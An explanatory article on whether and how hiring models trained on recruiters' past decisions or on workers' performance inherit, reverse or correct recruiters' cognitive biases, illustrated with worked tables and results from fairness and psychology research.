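# How hiring models learn recruiters' cognitive biases from past decisions

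## What a hiring model learns from, and the three biases in question

A hiring model is a computer program that scores or sorts job applicants, usually so that a person has to read only some of the applications closely. Employers and software vendors commonly build one from past applications and recruiters' decisions about them, from which the program learns which facts went with a favourable decision. ("Recruiter" here covers anyone who screens, interviews or selects applicants.) Some errors of judgement recur in the same form from one recruiter to the next, and psychologists call these cognitive biases. A model that imitates past decisions may imitate the biases too, and whether it does depends a good deal on what the employer recorded.

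### One application, from advertisement to appraisal

*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) divides hiring into sourcing, screening, selection and evaluation. When an employer is filling an accounting post, for example, sourcing is the stage at which it advertises the job, or a job platform recommends the vacancy to people whom its software ranks as likely matches. The hiring record is the stored applications, decisions and outcomes on which somebody can later train a model. It has an entry for each applicant but none for people who never saw the advertisement.

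At screening, a recruiter opens the résumé and passes or rejects it, and most applications end there. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, a 2025 analysis of hiring data, uses records of 799,000 applicants to eight US technology companies. The average posting attracted 233 applicants, of whom about 36 passed screening, about 7 got beyond the first interview, and around 2 received offers. The companies' software stored each résumé, the text of the posting, a few attributes such as sex and experience, and a yes or no for each stage. It stored no scores, so a decision looked the same whether the recruiter had agonised over it or never had a doubt. The records also omit the recruiter's mood, the application's place in the pile and the quality of the one before it.

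Many employers record a reason for each rejection, but they usually do so on a form. Michigan Tech, a US university, has its search committees pick a code from a drop-down menu and then name a qualification in the job description that the applicant lacks or has less of. It advises them to copy the wording from the description. A federal auditor had refused entries such as "Did not interview well" and asked for an explanation. The rule makes reasons easier to check, as intended, but a committee member who disliked an applicant's manner must express this as a shortfall in some listed skill, if they record it at all. This is one university's practice, though any employer that expects an audit has the same motive to write reasons this way.

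*Preservation of records made or kept*, a section of the US federal regulations in the eCFR, requires employers to preserve the hiring records they made or kept for one year. It does not require them to record the order in which recruiters saw the applications.

If our accountant accepts the offer, the next stage is evaluation. A manager rates the work, and the employer's files record promotions and length of stay. Only people who are hired get such ratings, a problem known as selective labels. The ratings are also human judgements, which can be wrong. Fabris and colleagues describe a loop in which a dismissal shortens an employee's tenure, and the models that screen the next applicants are commonly trained to predict tenure.

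Firms typically train screening models on recruiters' past decisions because performance data are scarce. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* gives the example of LinkedIn Recruiter, whose recommendation algorithm learns from recruiters' choices because LinkedIn cannot see how the people chosen perform at work.

### Features, labels and a table of six applicants

Developers usually train hiring models by supervised learning. They supply past cases, each consisting of features and a label. A feature is a recorded fact about an applicant that the model can use, such as a degree or a word in a résumé. The label is the outcome the model has to predict, such as "was interviewed" or "performed well". Training adjusts the model until its predictions come close to the known labels. The model can then predict a new applicant's label from the features alone.

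*Modeling Epistemological Principles for Bias Mitigation in AI Systems* (Vasconcelos, Cardonha and Gonçalves, 2017) illustrates hiring decisions with a table of four invented applicants and a separate list of right answers. The table below is similar but has six applicants. Its last column shows what a careful panel would have decided with unlimited time, which is information real employers don't have.

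| Applicant | Years of experience (feature) | Last employer (feature) | Interviewed? (label) | Careful panel's verdict (not recorded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | Large firm | Yes | Yes |
| B | 5 | Large firm | No | Yes |
| C | 1 | Large firm | Yes | No |
| D | 6 | Small firm | No | Yes |
| E | 5 | Small firm | No | Yes |
| F | 1 | Small firm | No | No |

The recruiter got four of the six decisions wrong. Among the three applicants from large firms, the recruiter wrongly rejected B and wrongly accepted C, so two got interviews, the same number as deserved them. Among the three from small firms, two deserved interviews, but the recruiter rejected all three.

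The errors on D and E show systematic bias, which leans the same way for the same kind of applicant, while those on B and C show noise, which is variation in judgement unrelated to anything about the applicant. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist told Evan Nesterak that bias is the average of the errors, noise is their variability, and the mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, each error is the recruiter's decision minus the panel's verdict. The errors for the large-firm applicants are 0, −1 and +1, with an average of zero, and those for the small-firm applicants are −1, −1 and 0, with an average of −2/3. The mean squared error is 2/3 in both groups, but it comes entirely from noise for the large-firm applicants, while for the small-firm applicants 4/9 comes from bias and 2/9 from noise.

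By this measure the recruiter served both groups equally badly. But a model trained on these labels would treat the groups very differently, because two-thirds of the applicants from large firms are labeled as interviewed, compared with none of those from small firms.

Noise also does harm when there are few cases. In this table, one of the four experienced applicants got an interview, compared with one of the two beginners, so a model might learn to count experience against applicants. Thousands more cases would correct this if the errors were random, but they would only reinforce the rule about small firms.

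Kahneman also pointed out that nobody can identify noise in a single judgement. B's rejection looks exactly like D's until one compares it with other judgements. Kahneman was mainly concerned with differences between people who judge the same case, but noise here also includes differences between one recruiter's good and bad days.

### Status quo, recency and affective bias

Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is the existing state of affairs or the default. A recruiter shows it by insisting on a degree that the post has always required, though the work no longer calls for one. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students written decisions, such as how to invest an inheritance. Some students saw a neutral list of options, and others saw one of the same options described as the investment they already held. More students chose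 an option when it was the existing one. Extrapolating to elections, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that an incumbent would win 59% of the vote against one evenly matched opponent, and 38.5% in a race between four candidates who would each get 25% in a neutral vote. The evidence for the bias is good, and includes field data on health plans and pensions, but none of it concerns recruiters. A vacancy also has no incumbent among its applicants. The nearest equivalent is the kind of person who already does the job.

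Recency bias means giving too much weight to what one saw last or what happened last. An interviewer shows it by remembering a fumbled final answer and forgetting the good half hour before it. Highhouse and Gallo (1997), in *Order Effects in Personnel Decision-Making*, trained 117 students as raters and showed them a candidate in two role-play exercises, one done well and one done badly. The later exercise weighed more heavily, whether the students rated the candidate after each exercise or only at the end. This is at least a selection task, although the raters were students. The study tested the order of information about one person, not the order of applicants in a pile.

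Affective bias means letting an emotional reaction, or the emotional tone of words, stand in for a judgement of merit. A recruiter shows this bias if they like an exuberant cover letter and then rate the writer's accounting skills more highly. *The feeling of throwing good money after bad*, a study of the sunk-cost fallacy, distinguishes two sources of emotion. Integral affect is part of how a person pictures the thing being judged, such as the cover letter. Incidental affect comes from something else, such as the weather or a quarrel at home. People can mistake a mood for a reaction to what they are judging. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* cites an experiment in which finding a coin in a copying machine changed how people rated their own well-being. This research is general psychology, so applying it to recruiters is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

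None of these biases is prejudice against a group, but they can combine with it. An interviewer with a recency bias favours a strong finish whether the applicant is a man or a woman. *Sure you are ready?*, a study of recruitment in male-dominated fields, describes a shortcut in which evaluators estimate an applicant's chances by their resemblance to earlier, "typical" holders of the job. Where those were mostly men, the shortcut works against women even if the recruiter bears them no ill will. Feelings can have a similar effect. Fabris and colleagues report that women are often penalised for seeming self-confident when others expect warmth from them. In both cases the hiring record shows only that women were interviewed at a lower rate, not which mechanism was responsible.

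### When a model can learn a bias

A model can learn a bias only if the bias leaves a pattern in the label that the recorded features can predict. So it is too sweeping to warn, as Emilio Castilla of MIT does in the opinion piece *AI is reinventing hiring*, that algorithms will "simply mirror" the unfairness that employers have not yet corrected.

A little algebra shows why. Let Y be the score an applicant would get from a fair reading, B the error the recruiter adds, and R the recorded features. The best a model can do is to predict the average label among applicants with the same features, and that average splits in two:

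E[Y + B | R] = E[Y | R] + E[B | R]

The last term is the part of the bias that enters the model. If it is the same for every set of features, it raises or lowers all the scores together and leaves the ranking as it was. If it differs between large-firm and small-firm applicants, the model will rank them differently. (With yes-or-no labels, random errors also pull the predicted chances towards the middle. That narrows the differences between applicants but does not reverse them, provided the errors strike everyone at the same rate and less than half the time.)

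Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, proved a version of this for bias between groups and tested it on 1,112 applications to a master's programme. They treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale of 4 to 20, as the truth. They then raised the men's scores and lowered the women's by a chosen average amount, and trained a model on the altered scores. The model worked from embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent a text, and did not receive the applicants' sex as a feature.

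To see what the model had learned, the researchers used language models to rewrite the applications in male and female versions, changing names, pronouns and similar cues. The switch moved the estimated probability that the applicant was a man by 0.91. Their formula therefore predicted that about nine-tenths of the gap they had put into the labels would reappear in the model's scores, and the measured gap broadly followed that prediction. Leaving out the column for sex made little difference because the rest of the text carried information about sex and so acted as a proxy for it. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's", is the best-known case that people explain this way.

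The researchers planted this bias themselves, so the experiment shows how a model can learn a bias but doesn't show how often this happens with real recruiters. The same reasoning applies to cognitive biases if we replace "male" with "read last". Suppose the recruiter rejected D and E because they were at the bottom of the pile. If they were there by chance, no feature would predict the error over many vacancies, and the model could not learn it. But if people from small firms tend to apply late, their last employer becomes a proxy for lateness, and the model will learn to score them lower. Similarly, a model can learn an affective bias triggered by the wording of a cover letter, because the text is recorded, but usually not one caused by a bad mood after lunch. Status quo bias is the most likely of the three to be learned, because a résumé consists largely of the facts that make an applicant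 resemble current staff.

The features predict decisions better at some hiring stages than at others. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* trained one model on screening decisions and another on hiring managers' decisions, both from résumés and job descriptions. Given one applicant who had passed and one who had not, the screening model ranked them correctly 83% of the time and the managers' model 68%, where guessing would give 50%. The managers' model had far fewer cases to learn from, which may account for part of the difference. Managers also meet the applicants, so their decisions can depend on things that aren't in the résumé.

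Recruiters' real skill also leaves predictable patterns, so a pattern that passes the test is not necessarily a bias. Telling bias from skill takes information like that in the last column of the table.

### Employer-trained models and general language models

All of this applies to a model that learns from the decisions of particular recruiters. Many employers now instead give a résumé and a job description to a large language model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and ask for an assessment. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, notes that such models learned from vast collections of internet text, not from a single company's hiring records. If one of them favours graduates of certain universities, that preference may not come from the employer's own recruiters.

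The preference also doesn't have to come from any text. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) cites experiments in which language models doing selection tasks developed biases about invented social groups. No earlier prejudice about these groups could exist, and the experimenters had controlled the candidates' actual quality. An audit that finds a bias in a general language model is therefore weak evidence that hiring models learn biases from recruiters.

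The kind of system an employer has depends on whether somebody fitted it to past hiring decisions, and on whose decisions those were. The technology alone doesn't show this. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) reports that modern résumé screeners often use variants of BERT, an earlier language model. The two models in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* were also language models, which the researchers had trained further on recruiters' and managers' decisions. Some developers now have large language models write artificial training data for hiring systems, in which case a bias may not be traceable to anyone.

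The two kinds of system can also affect each other through the people who use them. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* describes hiring experiments in which participants who worked with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly, and resisted only when the bias was extreme. An employer that later trained its own model on such decisions would pass on a language model's bias, even though the decisions were recorded as its recruiters' own.

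## Why it matters whether the model predicts the recruiter's choice or the worker's performance

A model that learns screening from past hires takes on any bias in those hires (*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, 2019). An employer that distrusts its recruiters' past decisions can instead train the model to predict a different label, such as how well the people it hired did the job. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) proved that under certain conditions this change causes "bias reversal", in which the more a recruiter discriminates against a group, the more the model favours it. If the model instead becomes less favourable to the group as the recruiter discriminates more, it inherits the bias.

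### A recruiter with two bars

Rambachan and Roth write mostly about police officers deciding whom to search, and extend the result to hiring briefly. In the hiring version, every applicant has recorded features X, such as years of experience, and traits U that the recruiter notices but nobody writes down, such as how the applicant handles an awkward question. The marker R is 1 for members of the group that the recruiter is biased against and 0 for everyone else. Y is 1 if the applicant would perform well in the job and 0 if not. The recruiter estimates the chance of good performance from everything they can see, and hires when

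E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c + τR

Here c is the ordinary threshold, and τ is the extra amount the recruiter requires from members of the group. For an unbiased recruiter, τ is zero.

Rambachan and Roth's example is a manager who is biased against African Americans. But they allow the manager's higher standard to come from preferences, costs or misperceptions, so the algebra should also fit a recruiter who needs more convincing about people from small firms.

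Bias against a group leads to more searches but fewer hires, because a search is bad for the person searched, while a job offer is good for the applicant. A biased officer needs less suspicion to search Black pedestrians and so searches more of them. If the officer searches every Black pedestrian, including those who aren't suspicious, the share caught with contraband is low, and a model trained on those searches predicts low risk for the group. A biased recruiter holds the group to a higher standard and hires fewer of them, but those few are exceptional, so a model trained on their performance predicts high performance for the group. In both cases, the model's predictions favor the group more as the human's bias grows.

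### Outcomes known only for the people hired

The employer learns Y only for the people the recruiter hired, a problem known as selective labels. If Y were missing for a random group of applicants, the remaining data would still be representative. But the recruiter chose whom to hire, and based that choice partly on U.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains why the standard statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples tend to fail in this situation. The corrections assume that the record contains everything relevant that influenced selection, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of being hired. But recruiters use unrecorded traits and always reject some kinds of applicant.

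This problem is at its worst in the previous section's table of six applicants, where nobody from a small firm got even an interview. A model trained on performance would have no small-firm cases to learn from. The reversal theorem doesn't help either, because it applies to a kind of applicant only if the recruiter hired at least a few of them. An employer could fill the gap by exploration, choosing some applicants partly to learn how people like them perform, as Li, Raymond and Bergman did in their résumé-screening experiment. In Cowgill's model, recruiters sometimes fill it by accident because they are inconsistent.

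### The same applicants under three labels

Suppose 300 accountants from large firms and 300 from small firms apply, and their records are identical apart from the last employer. In each group, 100 have a 0.4 chance of performing well, 100 have a 0.6 chance and 100 have a 0.8 chance, so both groups average 0.6. The recruiter can tell each applicant's chance from the interview but doesn't write it down.

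The recruiter hires large-firm applicants whose chance is at least 0.6, but holds small-firm applicants to a bar of 0.8. That gives 200 hires from large firms, of whom 60 + 80 = 140 perform well, and 100 hires from small firms, of whom 80 perform well. A developer could turn this record into three different labels:

| Label | Cases used in training | Large firm | Small firm | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
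| Performed well | Hired applicants only | 140/200 = 0.70 | 80/100 = 0.80 | Small firm |
| Was hired | All applicants | 200/300 = 0.67 | 100/300 = 0.33 | Large firm |
| Was hired and performed well | All applicants, with rejected ones counted as zero | 140/300 = 0.47 | 80/300 = 0.27 | Large firm |

The model can distinguish these applicants only by their last employer, so it would score each one at the average for their group. When trained on performance, it ranks every small-firm applicant above every large-firm one, but either of the other labels reverses that order.

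A developer gets the last label just by filling the empty performance fields with zeros. Rambachan and Roth note that this kind of prediction is common in some medical applications.

Their proof for the performance label takes a few lines. Let U* be the amount by which an applicant's chance of performing well, given the unrecorded traits, exceeds the average for people in the same group with the same record. For the group facing the higher bar,

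E[Y | X, R = 1, hired] = E[Y | X, R = 1] + E[U* | U* ≥ c + τ − E[Y | X, R = 1]]

A larger τ raises the cutoff for U*, and raising a cutoff never lowers the average of the values above it. In the example, the last term is 0.1 at the lower cutoff and 0.2 at the higher one. The other group's score does not change because its formula does not include τ.

For the hiring label, the score is the probability of clearing the cutoff, which can only fall as τ grows. The score for the combined label also falls, because each person the recruiter rejects lowers the expected number of successes and nobody is hired in their place.

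The theorem compares a group's score with what it would have been under a less biased recruiter. It doesn't guarantee that the group will outrank another. That happens in the example because the two groups are equally good. Favoring a group has the opposite effect and lowers its score. If the recruiter lowered the bar for small-firm applicants to 0.4 and hired all 300, their average performance would be 0.60, and the model would rank them below the large-firm applicants at 0.70. Rambachan and Roth similarly conclude that a model trained on the performance of people hired under affirmative action could end up biased against them.

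So far the model has had the group marker as a feature. If an employer removes it, the theorem still holds as long as the other features reveal the group completely. If they reveal it only in part, the gap between the groups can widen or narrow. A higher bar for one group removes its borderline hires from the data, which raises the average performance of hires with similar records. If those records are typical of the other group, that group gets most of the benefit.

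### The evidence for reversal and for inheritance

Rambachan and Roth tested their theorems on New York police records from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than 350,000 searches. They kept only stops that had led to a search and hid the results of some searches to simulate officers applying different standards to Black and white pedestrians. The officer's stated reason for the stop served as U, so they withheld it from the final models. As the simulated bias grew, the model trained on contraband found placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while the models trained on the other two labels placed more of them there. This confirms that the mathematics works on messy data, but the bias was artificial and the setting was policing, so the case for reversal in hiring is still mainly theoretical.

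The admissions experiment by Isley and colleagues tests more directly whether a model inherits bias from its labels, because it used human scores with a deliberately added bias as the labels. The largest bias raised men's scores by an average of 2.5 points and lowered women's by as much, and almost no women remained in the model's top fifth. The people it selected also had lower original scores, because weaker men had displaced stronger women.

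Inheritance is probably also the more common outcome in practice, since firms typically train screening models on decisions.

### Why a reversed bias is still an error

In the example, both performance-based scores are too high. The true average is 0.60 in each group, but the model estimates 0.70 for large firms and 0.80 for small ones, because it learned from people the recruiter had picked for traits the model cannot detect. Suppose an employer loses three times as much on a bad hire as it gains on a good one. Hiring an applicant is then profitable only if their chance of success is above 0.75. The recruiter could have picked out the best 100 of the 300 small-firm applicants, but the model would pass all 300, and the employer would lose money on them on average.

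*Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) compares the profits an employer earns from a disadvantaged group of applicants when a model is trained on recruiters' decisions or on workers' performance, assuming that hiring the whole group would lose money. As the prejudice in the data grows, profit from the model trained on performance falls steadily, because it approves more and more unqualified people. Profit from the model trained on decisions rises and then falls. The two are equally profitable at exactly one level of prejudice, and beyond it the employer earns more from the model trained on decisions, even though that model inherits the bias. At the extreme, the model trained on decisions hires nobody from the group and earns nothing, which is the better result only because the model trained on performance hires everybody at a loss.

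The employer also can't work out the right scores from the record alone. The 200 rejected small-firm applicants might all have failed or all have succeeded, so their group's true success rate could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.93. For the large-firm group, the range is 0.47 to 0.80. Because the ranges overlap, the data can't show which group has the higher success rate. The combined label treats the lowest figure in each range as the true rate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses a more general version of this problem and derives only partial answers when the decision-maker knows more than the record contains. Exact answers require assuming, among other things, that selection is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same record.

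### What the recruiter has to read correctly

The model can reverse the recruiter's bias only if the recruiter acted on traits that the data doesn't record. If the recruiter judged only from a stored résumé, there would be no U, so nobody would be hired for unrecorded strengths. A higher bar would then determine which kinds of résumé led to any hires, but the performance scores for those kinds would be correct, and the model would neither reverse nor inherit the bias. Interviews make reversal more likely because they give the recruiter information that isn't in the résumé.

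The recruiter must also read those traits correctly. If they still hire 100 of the 300 small-firm applicants but can't tell them apart and effectively choose at random, those hires will average 0.60, and the model will rank small firms below large ones. If the recruiter mistakes the weakest third for the strongest, the average drops to 0.40. Rambachan and Roth proved that a larger τ still raises the group's score when the recruiter's estimates contain random error, provided the error is unrelated to U and to performance and its distribution meets a technical condition. But they warn that the results may differ if recruiters rely on stereotypes or judge one group less accurately than another. Either seems quite likely when an interviewer meets someone from an unfamiliar background.

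*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied how well managers judged applicants at 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Among managers with similar applicant pools, those who appeared to hire against the test's recommendations made worse hires on average. So managers' private impressions were often mistaken when they conflicted with the test, though they may still have contained some useful information.

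Of the three cognitive biases, status quo bias fits the model best, since it can lead recruiters to set a higher bar for people with unusual recorded backgrounds. Recency and affective bias more often cause recruiters to misjudge U, which would weaken the selection that reversal depends on. This is an inference from the model that none of these studies tested.

### When the performance measure is biased too

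Rambachan and Roth assume that the employer measures Y without bias. Employers usually have a manager's rating instead, and a small bias in that rating can undo the reversal. In the example, 80 of the 100 small-firm hires perform well. If managers fail to credit 10 of those 80, the recorded rate falls to 0.70 and the two groups tie. If they fail to credit 20, it falls to 0.60, and the model ranks small-firm applicants lower even though it learned only from performance ratings.

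Research on race gives good reason to worry about bias in performance ratings. *A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings* (Kraiger and Ford, 1985) combined 74 studies of white raters and 14 of Black raters, and found that each group tended to rate its own members higher. The correlations between an employee's race and their rating were 0.183 for white raters and −0.220 for Black raters, or roughly 3% and 5% of the variation in ratings. These averages are modest, the studies are old, and psychologists have disagreed about whether such gaps reflect bias or real differences in performance. *The existence and nature of racial bias in supervisory ratings* (Stauffer and Buckley, 2005) reexamined the data behind the view that supervisors' ratings are free of racial bias and concluded that this view was mistaken.

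Averaging several years of ratings may not solve the problem, because errors can carry over from one year to the next, and those errors do not cancel out. Harvard Kennedy School describes a 2025 study by Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal of four review cycles at a multinational financial firm, where managers tended to rate people of colour lower than white employees. In one year, a software fault hid employees' self-ratings from their managers. The gaps between groups barely changed, apparently because managers relied on the previous year's ratings instead. But the study did not measure performance independently, so the gaps alone do not show how much was due to bias.

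An employer may also have several ratings that conflict. Benson, Li and Shue (2022), in *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*, studied 29,809 management-track employees at a North American retail chain, whose supervisors rated both their current performance and their future potential. Women were 7.4% more likely than men to get the top performance rating but 28% less likely to get the top potential rating, and 13% less likely to be promoted. Women later outperformed men with the same potential ratings. Women who were only narrowly promoted also did better than men who were narrowly promoted, as one would expect if women had been held to a higher standard.

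Benson and colleagues did not train a hiring model, but their figures suggest that a model predicting performance ratings would probably favour women, while one predicting potential or promotion would favour men. Men were more likely to leave when the firm passed them over, and managers appear to have rated men's potential higher partly to keep them. In a later summary, Benson and colleagues (2025) attribute the gap to this strategic retention and to stereotyping.

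Replacing ratings with an objective count removes the rater's opinion, but a manager's bias can still affect the work being counted. In *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017) studied cashiers at a French grocery chain whose schedules assigned them to different managers almost at random. They measured the managers' bias with an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how people sort words or pictures. Under biased managers, minority cashiers scanned items more slowly and were absent more often, apparently because those managers interacted with them less. Minority and majority cashiers performed equally well across all shifts, but minority cashiers did significantly better than majority cashiers on days with unbiased managers. A model trained on average performance would therefore score the two groups alike and miss that advantage,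 even if the performance data were perfectly accurate.

Customer ratings have similar problems, though in one case a simpler scale helped. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* describes a service that replaced its five-star scale with a thumbs up or down, after which the researchers no longer found racial disparities in workers' ratings or income. Under the old scale, HR Dive reports, non-white workers had earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. The researchers think the change helped because customers had to decide whether the job had been done well, and had fewer gradations in which to express bias.

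## When random inconsistency lets a model correct a bias, and when it fixes the bias in place

A recruiter may accept a résumé on Monday and reject an almost identical one on Friday, but a model gives identical records the same score. Psychologists noticed decades ago that this consistency can make a formula more accurate than the person it imitates. The formula still reproduces the person's biases, however. Whether a model can also correct a bias depends on the label it is trained on and on how inconsistent the recruiters were.

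### Formulas fitted to a judge

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Robyn Dawes, 1979) describes a 1971 study of admissions to the University of Oregon's graduate psychology program. A committee rated the applicants, and the faculty later rated the students who got in. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula fitted to the committee's ratings predicted the faculty's ratings better, with a correlation of 0.25, although it only reproduced the committee's habits.

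The method, which psychologists call bootstrapping, has also worked in other settings. In one study, 80 students predicted the grades of other graduate students, and the formula fitted to each student's predictions was more accurate than that student. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies slightly better than the formulas fitted to them (74% correct against 72%). That result reversed when another researcher rescaled the financial ratios.

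The usual explanation is that a judge's rating is a policy (the weight the judge gives each fact) plus a remainder that varies with factors such as mood and context. Fitting a formula to many ratings averages out the remainder and keeps the policy. If the Oregon committee gave too much credit for attending a selective college, the formula would do the same for every applicant.

Dawes's other results suggest that the committee's policy was not especially good. Formulas that gave each fact a random positive weight averaged 0.39, and a formula with equal weights reached 0.48. Much of the benefit may therefore come from adding up the right facts consistently, whoever chose the weights. The Oregon comparison is rather weak evidence about the committee, because only 23 of the 111 students had committee ratings on a comparable scale, and the applicants it rejected never received a faculty rating.

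### A recruiter who sometimes picks the better applicant

Bootstrapping treats inconsistency as an error to remove. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, showed that inconsistency can also be useful if the label includes an outcome. When a biased recruiter is inconsistent, a few people they would normally reject get a chance, and the employer learns how they perform.

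In Cowgill's model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two applicants to interview. Suppose one comes from a small firm and the other from a large one, and that this time the small-firm applicants are better. They pass the interview with probability p1 = 0.5, and the large-firm applicants with probability p0 = 0.3. The recruiter earns a reward r whenever the chosen applicant passes, but also gets a private satisfaction b from choosing the one from the large firm. A random shock η, such as a mood brought on by the weather or a sports result, pushes each choice one way or the other. The recruiter picks the small-firm applicant when

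r·p1 + η > r·p0 + b

This happens a fraction q of the time. A stronger bias lowers q, and larger shocks raise it towards one half. Because Cowgill is interested in biased recruiters, q never exceeds one half.

The employer then trains a model on a label that equals 1 for applicants who were interviewed and passed, and 0 for everyone else. Over many rounds, the label averages q·p1 for small-firm applicants and (1 − q)·p0 for large-firm applicants. The model always picks the type with the higher average. The table shows the results for four values of q.

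| q | Model's score, small firm | Model's score, large firm | Model always picks | Recruiter's pass rate | Model's pass rate | Model agrees with recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | Large firm | 0.30 | 0.30 | 100% |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.21 | Large firm | 0.36 | 0.30 | 70% |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.18 | Small firm | 0.38 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | Small firm | 0.40 | 0.50 | 50% |

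If the recruiter never wavers, the model copies the bias exactly and performs no better or worse. At q = 0.30, the recruiter picks the better applicant three times in ten, but the model never does, so the employer is worse off with the model and the pass rate drops from 0.36 to 0.30. At q = 0.40, the recruiter is still biased but has interviewed enough small-firm applicants that their successes outnumber those of large-firm applicants. The model therefore picks the better applicant every time, and the pass rate rises from 0.38 to 0.50.

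The switch comes when q·p1 overtakes (1 − q)·p0, which happens at

q = p0 / (p1 + p0)

or 0.375 in this example. Below that point the model fixes the bias in place, and above it the model corrects the recruiter's choices. (If the recruiter had no bias to begin with, noise would only do harm, and the model would improve matters by removing it.)

The threshold depends on how much better the stronger applicants are. If the large-firm applicants passed only 10% of the time, q would need to exceed only 0.17, because each small-firm applicant who got through would show a large advantage. If they passed 45% of the time, q would have to exceed 0.47, so the recruiter would have to choose almost at random. The mistakes that lose the employer the most performance are therefore the easiest to correct. Cowgill sometimes describes this as a large bias needing only a little noise, which is true only if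 "large" refers to the lost performance. A stronger preference for large firms, with everything else unchanged, lowers q and so requires more noise.

Even above the threshold, the model's scores remain biased unless the recruiter chose at random. At q = 0.40, the small-firm score is 1.11 times the large-firm score, but the true ratio of their pass rates is 1.67. This bias is harmless if the model only has to choose between these two types. But suppose some large-firm applicants have a certificate that raises their pass rate to 0.375, and the recruiter treats them like any others from large firms. Their score would be 0.6 × 0.375 = 0.225, so the model would rank them above small-firm applicants, who score 0.20 but are still much more likely to pass.

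Cowgill cites research suggesting that experts are more consistent than other people but also more biased towards their own area of expertise. Their decisions could therefore be better on average but worse as training data. An employer that trained its recruiters to be more consistent without reducing their bias could also make their decisions worse to learn from, for instance by lowering q from 0.40 to 0.30.

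### The same noise under other labels

Noise helps here because the label combines the recruiter's decision with the interview result. If the employer had trained the model to predict only who got an interview, the scores would be q for small-firm applicants and 1 − q for large-firm ones. Since q is below one half for any recruiter who isn't choosing at random, the model would always pick the large-firm applicant. Noise can't correct a bias when the label is only the recruiter's decision, for the same reason that Dawes's formulas kept the judges' policies.

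The employer could also train the model only on people who got interviews, to predict which of them passed. The scores would then be 0.5 and 0.3, the true pass rates, for any q above zero, so a little noise would be enough, given plenty of data. This relies on Cowgill's assumption that recruiters know nothing useful beyond what is in the record. If they do, the scores will be too high, as they were for the accountants in the previous section.

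Cowgill's engineers use the combined label because their data record who received an offer but not who got an interview. They also can't tell whether a recruiter's unexplained choices reflect noise or insight. Cowgill therefore regards the results as a lower bound on what a better-designed model could achieve.

This is consistent with Rambachan and Roth's proof that a model trained on the combined label inherits the recruiter's bias. They compare models trained on the decisions of more and less biased recruiters, while Cowgill compares a model with the recruiter whose decisions trained it. Both results appear in the table. If a stronger bias lowers q from 0.50 to 0.40, the small-firm score falls from 0.25 to 0.20, in line with Rambachan and Roth's theorem. Yet the model still picks the small-firm applicant every time, while the recruiter does so 40% of the time. If the bias grows until q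 is 0.30, the score falls again and the model stops picking small-firm applicants. So a model can inherit part of a bias and still treat the group better than the recruiter did, provided the bias is not too strong.

### Why a good fit can be a bad sign

Developers commonly check a hiring model by testing how well it reproduces past decisions. In the table, the model that copies the bias agrees with 100% of the recruiter's decisions, the one that makes matters worse agrees with 70%, and the one that raises the pass rate from 0.38 to 0.50 agrees with only 40%. Testing on new decisions by the same recruiter would give the same ranking, because those decisions contain the same bias. Developers who discard models that fit poorly may therefore discard the ones that would have improved hiring the most.

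A poor fit to the recruiter's decisions isn't evidence that a model is good either, since a coin toss would agree with the recruiter half the time. The employer needs to compare how the model's picks and the recruiter's picks perform, which usually takes a trial. For the same reason, the closer fit of the screening model in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* doesn't show that it would choose better employees than the managers' model.

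Inspecting a model's weights can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a recruiter in effect deducts ten points for lack of experience, and a model trained on that recruiter's decisions deducts four. An auditor who read the model's code would find a penalty for inexperience, but inexperienced applicants would be better off with the model than with the recruiter. Cowgill makes this argument and tries to prove that a model's weight on a trait and its effect on applicants with that trait can have opposite signs. The proof doesn't quite work, because with only two types of applicant the signs always match. But the argument holds for models that weigh several facts, as in the example above.

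### Differences between recruiters

The noise can also come from differences between recruiters. Suppose one recruiter picks small-firm applicants 10% of the time and a colleague picks them 70% of the time. If each handles half the applications, q is 0.40, and the model corrects the bias even though neither recruiter's habits change. Cowgill allows for this kind of noise, but only if the employer assigns applications to recruiters at random. If the recruiter with the 70% rate handles only applicants from one city, the city becomes a proxy for that recruiter. A model that uses location could then correct the bias in that city and keep it everywhere else.

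In *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*, Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022) looked for traits that make some graders consistently more generous than others. They used 100 recorded interviews from Aspiring Minds, an assessment company that scores video interviews automatically. The graders were 926 people in the United States and 1,133 people in India with experience in human resources. Each rated how likely they would be to hire the applicants in three randomly chosen interviews, and answered questionnaires about their own attitudes.

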